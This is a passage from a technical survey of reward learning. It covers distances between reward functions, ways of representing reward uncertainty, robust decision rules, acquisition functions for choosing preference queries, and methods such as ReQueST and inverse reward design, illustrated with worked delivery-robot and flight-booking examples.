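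*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) proposes a family of distances between reward functions that also account for how the environment works. Each one standardizes both reward functions by removing shaping and other changes that don't affect the ranking of policies, divides each result by its size, and measures the gap between the two. The distance is zero exactly when both reward functions rank all policies in the same order. It also gives upper and lower bounds on how much return a learner could lose by improving its policy under the wrong reward function. Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the correlation between distance and lost return was 0.856 for a STARC distance and 0.778 for EPIC.

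EPIC doesn't depend on how the environment works, which is useful if the robot may move somewhere new. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance can guarantee a minimum loss in every environment, because in some environments actions make no difference. STARC distances can also be hard to estimate. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated distance between two equivalent reward functions was about 0.9, when it should have been 0. The estimates still ranked the other reward functions in the expected order.

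### Storing the candidates

The robot can list three or four candidates, but a realistic problem has infinitely many, so methods need a compact way to store them.

A linear reward is a weighted sum of features that people choose, such as travel time and bumpiness. The method uses these features and the answers to produce a sample of, say, 1,000 sets of weights, each of them a candidate. After a new answer, it updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule, as in the thermostat table. This takes little computation, although more features require more samples. The main drawback is inflexibility, since no set of weights can express that the owner cares about flower beds if no feature records them.

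A Gaussian process (GP) avoids the weighted sum. It takes the answers and a kernel, a formula for how similar two behaviors are, and assumes that similar behaviors tend to have similar rewards. For any behavior it returns an average reward and a variance, and it tracks how errors about different behaviors are correlated. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) uses these variances and correlations to compute the uncertainty about the difference in return between two policies. The calculation is exact when each answer is a weighted sum of rewards plus Gaussian noise. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık and colleagues, 2020) fits a GP using only comparisons between trajectories.

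With the standard exact method, doubling the number of answers makes fitting a GP take about eight times as much computation. Some earlier versions modeled pairs of behaviors instead of single ones, which doubles the number of input dimensions and adds to the computation, as *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) points out. A good kernel is also hard to write for video or text.

An ensemble takes a behavior, or a prompt and a response, and returns one reward from each of its K networks. Training and storing K full networks takes about K times as much compute and storage as one. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, calculate that with five networks, the typical error in the estimated variance is about 71% of the variance. By the same formula, reducing it to 10% would take about 200 networks. The networks can also share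 the same mistakes and return similar rewards that are all wrong. Comparisons don't determine the constant added to the rewards, so networks can give a response different scores while predicting the same choices. It is therefore safer to measure how much they disagree about the difference in reward between responses.

Other methods need less computation for large models. The networks can share all but their last few layers. Alternatively, a Bayesian last layer keeps a probability distribution over only the final layer's weights. It gives a mean and a variance for each response after one pass through the network and a comparatively small extra calculation.

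An epistemic neural network takes two inputs, a behavior and a randomly drawn value z called the epistemic index. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) uses the index to express what the network does not know. When the network predicts rewards, each value of z gives a different candidate reward function. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) notes that an ordinary ensemble is a special case in which z is a number that identifies which network to use.

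Keeping z fixed across several questions lets the network predict the answers jointly. In the earlier example, one clip had a 95% chance of winning under half the candidates and a 5% chance under the other half. The chance that this clip wins two comparisons in a row is about 45%, but it would be 25% if every candidate gave the clip a 50% chance. Joint predictions can therefore distinguish epistemic uncertainty from randomness in people's answers. *Deep Exploration for Recommendation Systems* (2021) describes the epinet as a response to the computational demands of ensembles. The epinet attaches a small network to a large one and gives it z and the large network's last-layer features as input, so the method doesn't need many copies of the large network.

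All these methods can give misleading estimates of uncertainty, which researchers have tested most directly when choosing response pairs for language models.

### Choosing when no more answers are available

The learner still has to act when nobody can answer more questions or when the available questions can't distinguish between the candidates. Most methods pick one reward function that fits the feedback and treat it as true. Lazzati and Metelli instead consider every reward function that fits (the feasible set) and choose the option whose largest loss across that set is smallest. They don't average over the candidates because they assume no probabilities for them.

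Lazzati and Metelli give the example of a simulated person, Alice, who cares about the objects a driver passes on a road. The task is to estimate how much more she values always steering right than always steering left. The true difference is 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, including demonstrations and comparisons, the difference ranges from −0.62 to 1.02 across the remaining candidates, so it isn't clear which policy she prefers. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82, whereas an estimate from an arbitrary candidate could be wrong by 1.64. Lazzati and Metelli call the smallest achievable worst-case loss the "uninformativeness" of the feedback. If it is too large, the learner needs more feedback or must accept a weaker guarantee. When the learner must output a reward function, the most robust choice may lie outside the feasible set, much as the midpoint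 between two candidates need not be a candidate.

The loss from choosing a policy is its regret, which here means how much less return it earns than the best policy under the true reward function. Across the robot's original three candidates, R1 to R3, the lowest possible return is 0 for the lawn and 1 for both the path and the road, so comparing worst-case returns leaves the path and the road tied. The worst-case regret is 2 for the lawn, 1 for the path and 2 for the road, so minimizing worst-case regret selects the path.

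In language-model training, the usual approach is pessimism about value, which lowers the reward of a response when the ensemble disagrees about it. Hahami and colleagues show that three common rules are special cases or approximations of one formula:

cautious reward = −β · log(average of exp(−r/β))

The formula averages over the candidate rewards r for one response, and a smaller β makes it more cautious. The result approaches the mean reward as β grows and the minimum reward as β approaches 0. If the candidate rewards are normally distributed, the formula subtracts their variance divided by 2β from their mean, which is the third rule.

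The third rule, the variance rule, can go wrong when the ensemble splits into groups that disagree. Suppose eight networks give a response a reward of 2 and two give it −2. At β = 0.25, the full formula gives about −1.6, but the variance rule gives about −4.5, far below the lowest estimate. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule as a default for very small ensembles, because the finer details of the distribution are hard to estimate.

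Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that guarding against worst-case value makes training too cautious, and guard against worst-case regret instead. For each prompt, their method allows the true rewards to differ from the learned ones by up to a fixed total. Suppose two responses have learned rewards of 1 and 0.8. If the allowed error is 0.1, the best policy by worst-case regret always gives the first response. If it is 1, the policy gives the first response 60% of the time, and if it is 10, 51% of the time. Guarding against worst-case value would already split the two evenly at an allowed error of 1, regardless of which has the higher learned reward.

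In practice, the method adds a bonus for responses that have high learned rewards but that the policy rarely gives. Wang and colleagues scored the results with a separate reward model in place of human judgment. Their method's peak score was 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO, two standard training algorithms, and 0.79 for training on worst-case value.

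## Choosing the question that best separates the candidates

A person's answer to a comparison gives at most one bit of information, and answering takes time, so it matters which comparisons the robot asks about. Most methods choose them with the same loop:

1. Keep a posterior over the candidate reward functions, usually in the form of a sample of them.
2. For each possible question, calculate how probable each answer is under each sampled candidate, and turn these probabilities into a score.
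3. Ask the question with the highest score.
4. Update the posterior with the answer by Bayes' rule, then return to step 2.

The score in step 2 is an acquisition function, which measures how useful a possible question would be. The methods differ mainly in which function they use.

### Questions that people cannot answer

When the robot updates its posterior, the candidates' probabilities add up to less than 1 until it rescales them, as in the thermostat example. The missing amount is the volume that the answer removes. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, choose the question that removes the most volume on average. For a question with two options, let p be the probability that the person chooses the first option, averaged over the candidates. Choosing it removes 1 − p, and choosing the other removes p, so the average is:

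expected volume removed = p·(1 − p) + (1 − p)·p = 2p(1 − p)

This is largest when p = 0.5, so the method looks for questions whose answers it can't predict. It also constructs the clips to compare instead of taking them from recordings. In a driving simulator, it learned the desired reward function faster than methods that did not choose their questions or did not construct their clips.

This score can favor questions whose answers are unpredictable only because the person has no preference. If both clips are identical, p is 0.5 under every candidate, and the score reaches its maximum although the answer reveals nothing. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) prove this in *Asking Easy Questions* and argue that volume removal works in practice only because the search for the best question usually stops at a different, more informative question. Even when the clips differ, the difference may be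 too small to see. Suppose a robot is learning how fast to reach for a plate, and the person's preferred speed seems equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 meters per second. Splitting that range in half leads the robot to ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 meters per second.

Bıyık and colleagues choose questions by information gain instead:

information gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each candidate's prediction)

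Here H(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty, in bits, of a prediction with two possible outcomes. It is 1 at p = 0.5 and 0.29 at p = 0.95. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty from the person's own indecision, which would remain even if the robot knew the right candidate.

For the earlier pair of clips, where half of the candidates predict 95% and the other half 5%, the information gain is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits. For two identical clips, the gain is 1 − 1 = 0. Volume removal gives both questions the same score, 0.5. Information gain therefore favors questions that the robot can't predict but the person can answer confidently, without an extra term for how easy the question is to answer.

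Bıyık and colleagues tested this with 15 people in two simulated tasks, driving and tossing an object into baskets, and with 12 people and a real robot arm. Each participant answered 30 questions, half chosen by each method, in random order. In all three tasks, participants rated the information-gain questions as easier. In the simulated tasks, they also saw significantly fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart and preferred the behavior the robot learned from the information-gain questions.

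In separate tests with simulated users, learning was faster with information gain than with volume removal in all four tasks. It was still faster when users could answer "about equal", an option that stops identical clips from getting the top score. But the method relies entirely on a model of how people choose to estimate which questions are easy, and a wrong model would make those estimates wrong.

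### Information about the reward or about the best route

Information gain counts every difference between the candidates, including those that would not change what the robot does. To show why this matters, we can replace the delivery robot's R4 with a new candidate and make all four equally likely.

| Candidate | Lawn (L) | Path (P) | Road (D) | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Lawn |
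| R2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | Path |
| R3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Road |
| R4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | Path |

The robot starts with log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty about the reward function. Its uncertainty about the best route is only 1.5 bits, because the path is best with probability 1/2 and the lawn and the road with probability 1/4 each. We again assume that the owner always names the better route.

If the robot asks "Lawn or road?", the owner says "lawn" under R1 and R4 and "road" under R2 and R3. Either answer leaves two equally likely candidates, so the robot gains 2 − 1 = 1 bit about the reward function. The two remaining candidates have different best routes, which are the lawn and the path after "lawn", and the path and the road after "road". This leaves one bit of uncertainty about the best route, so the robot gains only 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 bits about it.

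If the robot asks "Lawn or path?", the owner says "lawn" only under R1. The information about the reward function is:

−(1/4)·log₂(1/4) − (3/4)·log₂(3/4) = 0.811 bits

The answer "lawn" settles the best route. After "path", the path is best with probability 2/3 and the road with probability 1/3, which leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty. The information about the best route is:

1.5 − (3/4)·0.918 = 0.811 bits

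The robot therefore learns more about the reward function by asking "Lawn or road?" and more about the best route by asking "Lawn or path?" Before any question, the robot should take the path, which is worth 1.75 on average. Asking "Lawn or road?" leaves the expected reward at 1.75, because after either answer the path is still at least as good as any other route. Asking "Lawn or path?" raises the expected reward to 2.

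The better first question depends on whether the robot needs to find only the best route or the exact reward function. To find the best route, it needs an average of 1.75 questions if it starts with "Lawn or path?" and always 2 if it starts with "Lawn or road?". To identify the reward function, it needs an average of 2.25 if it starts with "Lawn or path?" and 2 if it starts with "Lawn or road?". The extra questions separate R2 from R4, which both recommend the path.

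Noisy answers can change which question is more informative. If the owner's answers follow the Bradley-Terry model, "Lawn or road?" gives more information than "Lawn or path?" even about the best route, 0.24 bits compared with 0.16. The lawn and the road differ more in value on average, so the owner's answers are more reliable. If we triple all the rewards, which reduces the noise, "Lawn or path?" again gives more information, 0.61 bits compared with 0.49.

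### Scoring questions by their effect on behavior

In real tasks, many reward functions can lead to nearly the same behavior. In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) drew 3,000 random sets of reward weights for a driving task. The errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the errors in the resulting behavior fell into a few clusters because many different weights led to almost the same path.

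Their method looks for two candidates that are both probable and would each lose a lot by following the other's best behavior. It then asks the person to compare those two behaviors. Wilde and colleagues measure the loss as a ratio of costs. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, write the same idea with differences in reward. For candidates a and b, whose best behaviors are A and B:

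score = P(a)·P(b)·[Rₐ(A) − Rₐ(B) + R_b(B) − R_b(A)]

Wilde and colleagues compared the maximum-regret method with information gain over ten questions, using simulated users. In the driving task with four features, the two methods performed about equally well. In a version with more features, the maximum-regret method was close to the best behavior in three quarters of trials after eight questions. With information gain, the median cost after ten questions was still about 5% above the best possible.

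The difference was larger for a mobile robot with 19 weights to learn. Nearly all the maximum-regret trials had found the best path after five questions, while the average error with information gain was still about 15% after eight. The maximum-regret questions were also at least as easy to answer. In the four-feature driving task, simulated users chose the truly better option 94% of the time, compared with 84% for information gain. The method's main practical drawback is that finding the best behavior for every candidate it considers can take a lot of computation.

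Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL), the method of Lindner and colleagues, also compares good behaviors, but it can ask about other things. It can request a rating of a single state, for example, even though no policy consists of that state alone. With G(π) as the uncertain return of policy π, it works in two steps:

1. Choose the policies π₁ and π₂ that maximize H(G(π₁) − G(π₂)).
2. Choose the question q that maximizes I(G(π₁) − G(π₂); answer to q).

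H is the uncertainty about the difference in return, and I is the information that the answer gives about that difference. The method generates the policies by Thompson sampling, drawing several reward functions from the posterior and training a policy for each.

Lindner and colleagues considered scoring each question by how much its answer would reveal about which policy is best, as in the four-candidate example. They decided against it because tracking a probability for every possible policy is impractical, and because it hardly matters which of two policies is better if their returns are almost equal.

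The IDRL paper illustrates the idea with a robot that collects food on a small grid. The robot can take only four steps, and it can ask a person to rate the cherry, the pear, the apple and the corn. Only two policies could plausibly be best. Both collect the cherry and neither collects the pear, so those two ratings can't affect the choice. With IDRL, the robot asks only about the apple and the corn, which takes two questions instead of four.

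IDRL's advantage was large in a bigger task, where a simulated robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. A program rated clips of behavior using the true reward. After 20 ratings, a swimming robot trained with IDRL had a regret of 2.4, compared with 11.8 when questions were chosen at random and 13.3 when they were chosen for information gain about the reward. For a four-legged robot, the figures were 2.2, 15 and 17.2. Trying to learn about the reward everywhere was no better than asking random questions, because most of the questions concerned parts of the corridor that did not yet matter.

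IDRL took about 40 hours on these tasks, most of it spent updating the policies, while the alternatives took two or three. Choosing the policies only once, at the start, cut the time to 20 hours for the swimmer and 10 for the four-legged robot, but raised the regret to 7.6 and 12.

On eight standard robot-control tasks with neural-network rewards and 1,400 comparisons, IDRL learned good policies faster on average than random choice or information gain. The results varied a lot by task. IDRL was clearly ahead with the one-legged Hopper, about level with Walker2d, and behind random choice with HalfCheetah. Lindner and colleagues warn that IDRL might not be the best way to learn a reward function for use in other environments, because it ignores whatever doesn't matter in the current one.

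Ellis and colleagues address this problem by letting the designer decide which candidates count as similar. Their method chooses the question after which the remaining candidates should be most alike:

score = sum over answers of P(answer) × average similarity of two candidates drawn from the posterior after that answer

For instance, the designer can count two candidates as equal if they lead to the same behavior. The robot then has no reason to ask questions that would only separate them. By Bayes' rule, the score equals an average over the current posterior, so the method doesn't have to draw a new sample for every possible answer. Information gain is a special case of this score.

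The table compares the scores of the two questions in the four-candidate example, assuming noiseless answers. The maximum regret scores leave out the probabilities, which are the same for every pair of candidates.

| Acquisition function | "Lawn or road?" | "Lawn or path?" |
|---|---|---|
| Volume removal | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Information about the reward function | 1 bit | 0.811 bits |
| Maximum regret | 4 | 3 |
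| IDRL, second step | 1 bit | 0.811 bits |
| Ellis and colleagues, similarity 1 if the best route is the same and 0 otherwise | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Information about the best route | 0.5 bits | 0.811 bits |

Maximum regret and IDRL also choose "Lawn or road?", although both are designed to improve behavior. They compare two routes at a time, and the lawn and the road are the two whose difference in value is most uncertain. But while the robot is unsure, it would take neither, because the path is a good compromise. We built this small example to make the criteria disagree, so it doesn't contradict these methods' good experimental results.

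The similarity measure can also be defined for the setting where the robot will eventually work. Ellis and colleagues tested this by asking simulated users questions in one setting and evaluating the learned reward function in another, with information gain as the baseline.

- In an artificial task with 15 features, ten of the features had a different distribution in the new setting.
- In a feeding task, the method asked about one model of robot arm, a Sawyer, and the reward function then had to work for another, a Jaco.
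- In a writing task, the method asked about comments from a Reddit forum on veterinary questions, and the reward function then had to judge comments from a philosophy forum.

The new method learned better reward functions than information gain in all three tests, by up to 85%. Ellis and colleagues expected each similarity measure to do best when they also used it for evaluation. In the writing task, however, a measure based on predicting answers eventually beat one based on rankings, even when the rankings measure was used for evaluation. The researchers suspect this may be because the method looks only one question ahead.

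### Looking only one question ahead

All these methods are greedy. They choose the question that looks best now without planning later ones, which can be short-sighted. In the four-candidate example, asking "Lawn or road?" does not by itself raise the expected reward, so a robot that scored questions by their immediate effect on reward would give it a score of zero. But after either answer, one more question identifies the best route and raises the expected reward to 2.25.

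Planning the whole sequence of questions is impractical because later questions depend on earlier answers, and finding the best plan is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. If a question can never become more useful as other answers come in, a property called adaptive submodularity, greedy choice achieves at least 63% of the best plan's improvement with the same number of questions.

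Bıyık and colleagues gave a guarantee of this kind for information gain in 2019 but withdrew it in the journal version, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020). They explain that information gain lacks adaptive submodularity, because a surprising answer can make other questions more useful. Suppose one candidate has a probability of 0.9 and another has 0.1. A question that separates them perfectly is worth 0.47 bits. If the robot first asks a question with 90% reliable answers and gets an answer that favors the less likely candidate, the two become equally probable, and the perfect question is then worth 1 bit. Volume removal has a guarantee, but it applies to the volume before rescaling, which is a poor measure of how much the robot learns.

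The same issue affects the decision to stop. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a cost from the information gain of each question, for the person's time or effort, and stop when no question is worth its cost:

stop if the largest value of (information gain − cost) is below zero

They prove that stopping is then optimal, but only compared with asking a list of questions fixed in advance. A robot that chooses its second question after hearing the first answer can sometimes gain more than it would from any fixed list, so the rule may stop it too early. In their simulations, the rule still came close to the best balance of information and cost.

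It is unclear how much worse greedy choice is than planning ahead in practice, since these experiments mostly compare greedy methods with each other. In the four-candidate example, a greedy robot that maximizes information about the best route needs 1.75 questions on average, as few as any plan. The robot can also use each answer to adjust what it asks next. Starting with better information helps too, and Bıyık, Losey and colleagues recommend collecting demonstrations first so that the questions can focus on what the demonstrations left unclear.

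### Guarantees that depend on the problem

The number of questions needed also depends on the particular problem, but most guarantees are based on the hardest problem of a given size, so they are no better for an easy one. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) proves a guarantee that improves when the problem is easier. The learner has a fixed set of response pairs and must predict the better response in every pair.

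For each pair, the learner has an estimated difference in reward and a margin of error. If the margin is smaller than the difference, the learner already knows which response is better, even if the margin is wide. Zhao and Jun's simpler method therefore asks about the pair with the highest value of:

remaining uncertainty = margin of error − |estimated difference in reward|

Suppose there are d unrelated pairs, and the rewards differ by 1 in every pair except the last, where they differ by only ε. A method that always asks about the pair with the widest margin spreads its questions almost evenly and needs roughly d/ε² answers to settle the last pair. Zhao and Jun's method stops asking about the easy pairs early and needs roughly d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 answers for the first method and 200 for the second, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

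The general guarantee applies to a more elaborate method, which repeatedly calculates how best to divide its questions among the pairs. Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound on the number of answers that any method with such a guarantee needs. The main term of their bound for this method is within a constant factor of that lower bound. The factor grows with the largest difference in reward, and is about 19 for differences of up to 5. The method has to ask all its questions a second time at the end, because its margins of error are valid only if the choice of questions doesn't depend on the answers.

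In tests on Anthropic's dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless responses, the simpler method predicted preferences more accurately than five alternatives. One alternative, which always asks about the pair with the smallest estimated difference, improved slowly at first but eventually came close to the simpler method's accuracy.

This approach favors questions about near-ties that are still unsettled, while information gain tends to avoid such questions because people can't answer them reliably. The two differ because Zhao and Jun require the right order for every pair, and near-ties take the most answers to order correctly. In the example, about half of the 200 answers go to the one pair where a mistake would lose the least reward. For a robot that only needs to behave well, this would usually be a poor use of the owner's time.

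### Batches and larger reward models

Choosing one question at a time can be slow, because the robot has to update its posterior and search for a new question after every answer. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) chose several questions at once to shorten the wait in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*. Zhao and Jun used batches of 50 because human labelers take time to return their answers.

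The questions that work best together in a batch may not be the ones with the highest individual scores. Suppose the delivery robot has to send the owner two questions at once. The answers to "Lawn or path?" and "Path or road?" together identify the best route, whichever of the four candidates is correct. No pair that includes "Lawn or road?" does this, even though that question gives the most information about the reward function on its own. A drawback of batching is that the robot sometimes asks more than it needs to. For example, "Path or road?" is unnecessary if the owner answers "lawn" to the first question.

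Information gain is also hard to estimate for large reward models, because it requires many samples from the posterior, which are easy to draw for a handful of weights but not for a neural network. Many methods therefore use an ensemble of reward models and choose the pair on which the members' predicted winners are most evenly split. This ignores the size of the predicted differences, so the chosen pair can be two clips that every member scores almost equally.

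*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) makes information gain practical for neural networks by tracking uncertainty along only a few directions of parameter change. The method first trains the network on a small set of answers, finds the directions in which the parameters moved most, and from then on lets them vary only along those directions. An extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for estimating a quantity from noisy measurements, keeps a normal distribution over the possible parameter values and updates it after each answer. The method can then draw as many reward models from this distribution as it needs. Each update uses only the latest answer, whereas an ensemble retrains every network on all the answers so far.

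On simulated control tasks, this approach learned at least as much from the same number of questions as four other ways of estimating uncertainty, and it ran much faster. Policies trained on its reward models were competitive with those from the other methods, so its clearest benefit was faster computation.

Better questions can't make up for candidate reward functions that are too simple to match the true one. In the simulations of *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), choosing questions actively sped up learning, and the relative advantage grew when the answers were noisier. But a linear reward model stopped improving while it still got more than 10% of preferences wrong. A Gaussian process, which could represent the curved shape of the true reward function, kept improving when questions were chosen the same way.

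## Asking about imagined behavior and about reward functions themselves

A question separates two candidate reward functions only if they predict different answers, and the agent may never have been in a situation where they do. Suppose the delivery robot takes 4 minutes by the lawn and 5 by the road, and each minute costs 1 unit of reward. Under one candidate, the owner minds a drive across the lawn as much as 2 extra minutes, and under the other, as much as 6. The road has the higher reward under both. If the candidates are equally likely and the owner's answers follow the Bradley-Terry model, asking "Lawn or road?" gives only 0.13 bits of information about which is correct. If roadworks made the road take 8 minutes, the lawn would have the higher reward under the first candidate and the road under the second, so the same question would give 0.47 bits. The robot can ask the owner to imagine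 the roadworks instead of waiting for them to happen.

Some situations are also too dangerous to create. If a robot had to drive into the garden pond before it could ask about the pond, the answer would come too late to prevent damage.

### Searching for a behavior to ask about

ReQueST, short for reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization, lets a person judge behavior that the agent has never carried out. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, describe these steps:

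1. The agent acts at random with nobody watching, and the program trains a model of the environment on the recordings. The model predicts which starting states are likely and what follows each action.
2. The program searches for the trajectory τ with the highest value of J(τ) + λ·log p(τ). J is an acquisition function, p(τ) is the trajectory's probability under the environment model, and λ sets how much realism counts.
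3. The user labels each step of that trajectory as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. The program retrains an ensemble of reward models on all the labels so far and returns to step 2.
5. Once the user is satisfied with what the reward model treats as good and bad, the agent starts work in the real environment. It plans ahead using the environment model and the learned reward.

The ideal question is the one whose answer would most improve the final agent, but calculating which question that is is impractical. Reddy and colleagues therefore use four simpler objectives and search for a separate trajectory for each. The last column gives an example from a car-racing video game.

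| Objective | Purpose | What the search found |
|---|---|---|
| Most disagreement within the ensemble | To get labels that are likely to change the reward model | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
| Highest predicted reward | To catch behavior that the reward model wrongly rates as good | The car follows the road and takes a turn |
| Lowest predicted reward | To collect examples of unsafe states | The car leaves the road as quickly as possible |
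| Greatest difference from labeled trajectories | To add variety while the uncertainty estimates are still poor | The car stands still |

The main test of safety was a navigation task on a square map with a hidden trap. The agent started training in the lower left corner, far from the trap, but was tested from the opposite corner, beside the trap, and had to go around it to reach the goal. Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with two methods that collected feedback only on real behavior in the training environment. The reward models trained with those methods never classified any state as unsafe, and their agents got caught in the trap about 75% of the time. With ReQueST, the reward model correctly classified every unsafe state, and the agent never entered the trap.

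The search also corrected a false generalization. The initial demonstrations showed neutral states near the start and good ones farther up and to the right, so the reward model predicted that going even farther would be better. The first searches for high reward therefore led to the far corner, where the user labeled the states neutral.

This test was set up to favor ReQueST. The researchers wrote the environment model by hand and set λ to 0, so the search could place the agent anywhere on the map, even where no real move would have taken it. A simpler method that asked about random positions also learned the task, but needed more questions. So most of the benefit came from being able to ask about the far corner at all. When the agent started from the same place in training and testing, ReQueST did no better than asking about real behavior, and sometimes did worse.

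The car-racing game was harder because the states were images. The true reward was 10 for reaching a new patch of road and −1 for leaving the road. ReQueST's final performance was at least twice that of the methods that used feedback on clips of real driving, which were repetitive and rarely showed the car off the road. Leaving out the searches for low reward hurt the results most. Realism also mattered here. The best clips started from a real image and followed the environment model's predictions. Less constrained searches produced clips that people could not have understood.

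In all these experiments, a program that knew the true reward played the user. It could label any clip correctly, however strange.

### Imagined clips judged by people

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022), Rahtz, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment with hired contractors. The agent saw a 3D arena from a first-person view and had to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version, the arena had no walls, and falling off the edge counted as unsafe.

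Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours steering the agent while trying to stay safe, and the environment model learned from the recordings. Judging the imagined clips took only another 10 hours. For each clip, a contractor drew a curve showing how well the agent was doing at each moment. The first 500 clips showed random actions, and the next 200 came from searches for the highest and lowest predicted rewards.

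The resulting agent ate two apples on average. An agent that moved at random ate one and fell off in about half of its attempts. A standard reinforcement learning agent, which received the true reward, learned to eat all three, but it fell more than 900 times during training even in the best case. ReQueST reduced unsafe events by a factor of 3 to 20, and contractors' mistakes caused all those that remained in training. Removing the recordings of those mistakes did not make the final agent noticeably less safe. The agent could learn to avoid the edge without any examples of a fall because the contractors gave low scores for getting close.

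Rahtz and colleagues point out that some dangers arise without such warning. For example, a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe the moment it opens its gripper.

The form of the feedback made a large difference. With the three labels from the original method, the agent barely managed to eat one apple, because only about 10 of the first 500 clips showed an apple being eaten. A curve also gave information about all the clips in which the agent only moved closer. The study did not compare the 200 searched-for clips with additional random ones, so it shows that the approach can work with real people but not how much the search contributes.

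Errors in the environment model were the main weakness. Apples flickered in and out of view, and the learned rewards flickered with them. Long clips sometimes degraded into a jumble of colors. The researchers told the contractors to score a clip 0 if it was too blurry to follow, so a danger hidden by the blur would have counted as neutral. The researchers suspected that the model's design was limiting its accuracy, because its predictions stopped improving much at around 100,000 recordings.

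They also had no reliable way to check a reward model without using it. Its error on held-out clips was a poor predictor of how the agent would perform, so they chose the reward model's settings by testing agents in the true arena. With a real robot, such testing would bring back the risk the imagined clips were supposed to avoid.

### A written reward function as evidence

People can also answer questions about reward functions instead of behavior. This approach began with *Inverse Reward Design* (IRD; Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), which treats the reward function a designer writes as evidence about what the designer wants, not as a definition of it.

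In one example, Alice writes a reward function for a robot that has to cross grass and dirt. She never thinks about lava because her training environment has none. A function that penalizes lava and one that ignores it would lead to the same behavior there, so we can't tell from the one she writes which she would prefer. A robot that later comes to a lava field should treat both as possible.

IRD expresses this as a probability. If r is a candidate for the true reward function, the chance that the designer writes the function w is:

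P(w given r) = exp(β·V(w, r)) / sum over every available w′ of exp(β·V(w′, r))

V(w, r) is the average reward, measured by r, that a robot earns when it optimizes w in the training environment. A larger β means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule then turns these probabilities into a posterior over the candidates. The sum is hard to compute because it requires working out the robot's behavior for every function the designer could have written, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had to approximate it.

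Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot then planned for the worst case among several candidate reward functions drawn from the posterior. In small grid worlds, it avoided lava that the designer had forgotten to mention. But it would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold for the same reason, and they expected that it would be better to use the uncertainty to ask the designer follow-up questions.

### Choosing between deliberately flawed reward functions

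Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) developed those questions in *Active Inverse Reward Design* (AIRD). The designer sees a small set of reward functions and picks the one that would lead to the best behavior in the training environment. AIRD often omits the best function from the set so that the designer has to choose between flawed ones.

They illustrate this with an assistant that books flights. Alice would pay $5 extra to avoid a layover and $3 extra to avoid flying overnight. Suppose the training environment offers three flights:

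| Ticket price | Layover | Overnight | Price plus inconvenience to Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | Yes | Yes | $14 |
| $7 | No | Yes | $10 |
| $8 | Yes | No | $13 |

If Alice writes a reward function that counts only the price and layovers, the assistant books the $7 flight. This is the best flight, so she doesn't notice that she forgot about overnight flights. Any overnight penalty below $6 would have led to the same booking, so her reward function barely narrows down what that penalty should be.

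Now suppose she must choose between two reward functions that both ignore layovers. The first counts only the price, so an agent following it books the $6 flight. The second adds a $3 penalty for flying overnight, so an agent following it books the $8 flight. She picks the second reward function. Both flights have a layover, so if she made no mistake, she is willing to pay more than $2 to avoid flying overnight.

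AIRD chooses the set with the highest information gain, using the IRD formula to predict the designer's answers. The sum in that formula now covers only the few functions in the set, so it takes much less computation. Suppose there are two equally likely candidates, one in which Alice doesn't mind flying overnight and one in which she would pay $3 to avoid it. With β = 1, the probability that she picks the function that books the $8 flight is 0.12 under the first candidate and 0.73 under the second. If she picks it, the second candidate's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.86. The question's information gain is 0.30 bits. Adding a third function that books the $7 flight would reduce this to about 0.02 bits, because she would almost certainly pick that one under either candidate.

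Mindermann and colleagues tested two kinds of question. A discrete query is a short list of complete reward functions, which the program builds by adding the most informative remaining function at each step. A feature query fixes most of the weights and asks the designer to set the rest, like moving a slider and watching how the behavior changes. This kind of query covers many reward functions without giving the designer a long list.

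The tests used flight booking and a grid world in which a robot should approach some objects and avoid others. After each of 20 questions, the researchers measured how much reward the agent lost in 100 new environments. Even randomly chosen small sets did better than full IRD after as few as five questions, although larger sets were more informative at first. Choosing the sets for information gain helped further, and building them one function at a time worked as well as searching through 10,000 random sets. Feature queries worked with only one adjustable weight.

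The reward functions in the questions can be simpler than the true one. Questions about plain weighted sums of features were enough for the method to infer a true reward function with hundreds of interactions between features. But when the researchers assumed that the true reward function was also a weighted sum, the method became confident in wrong answers.

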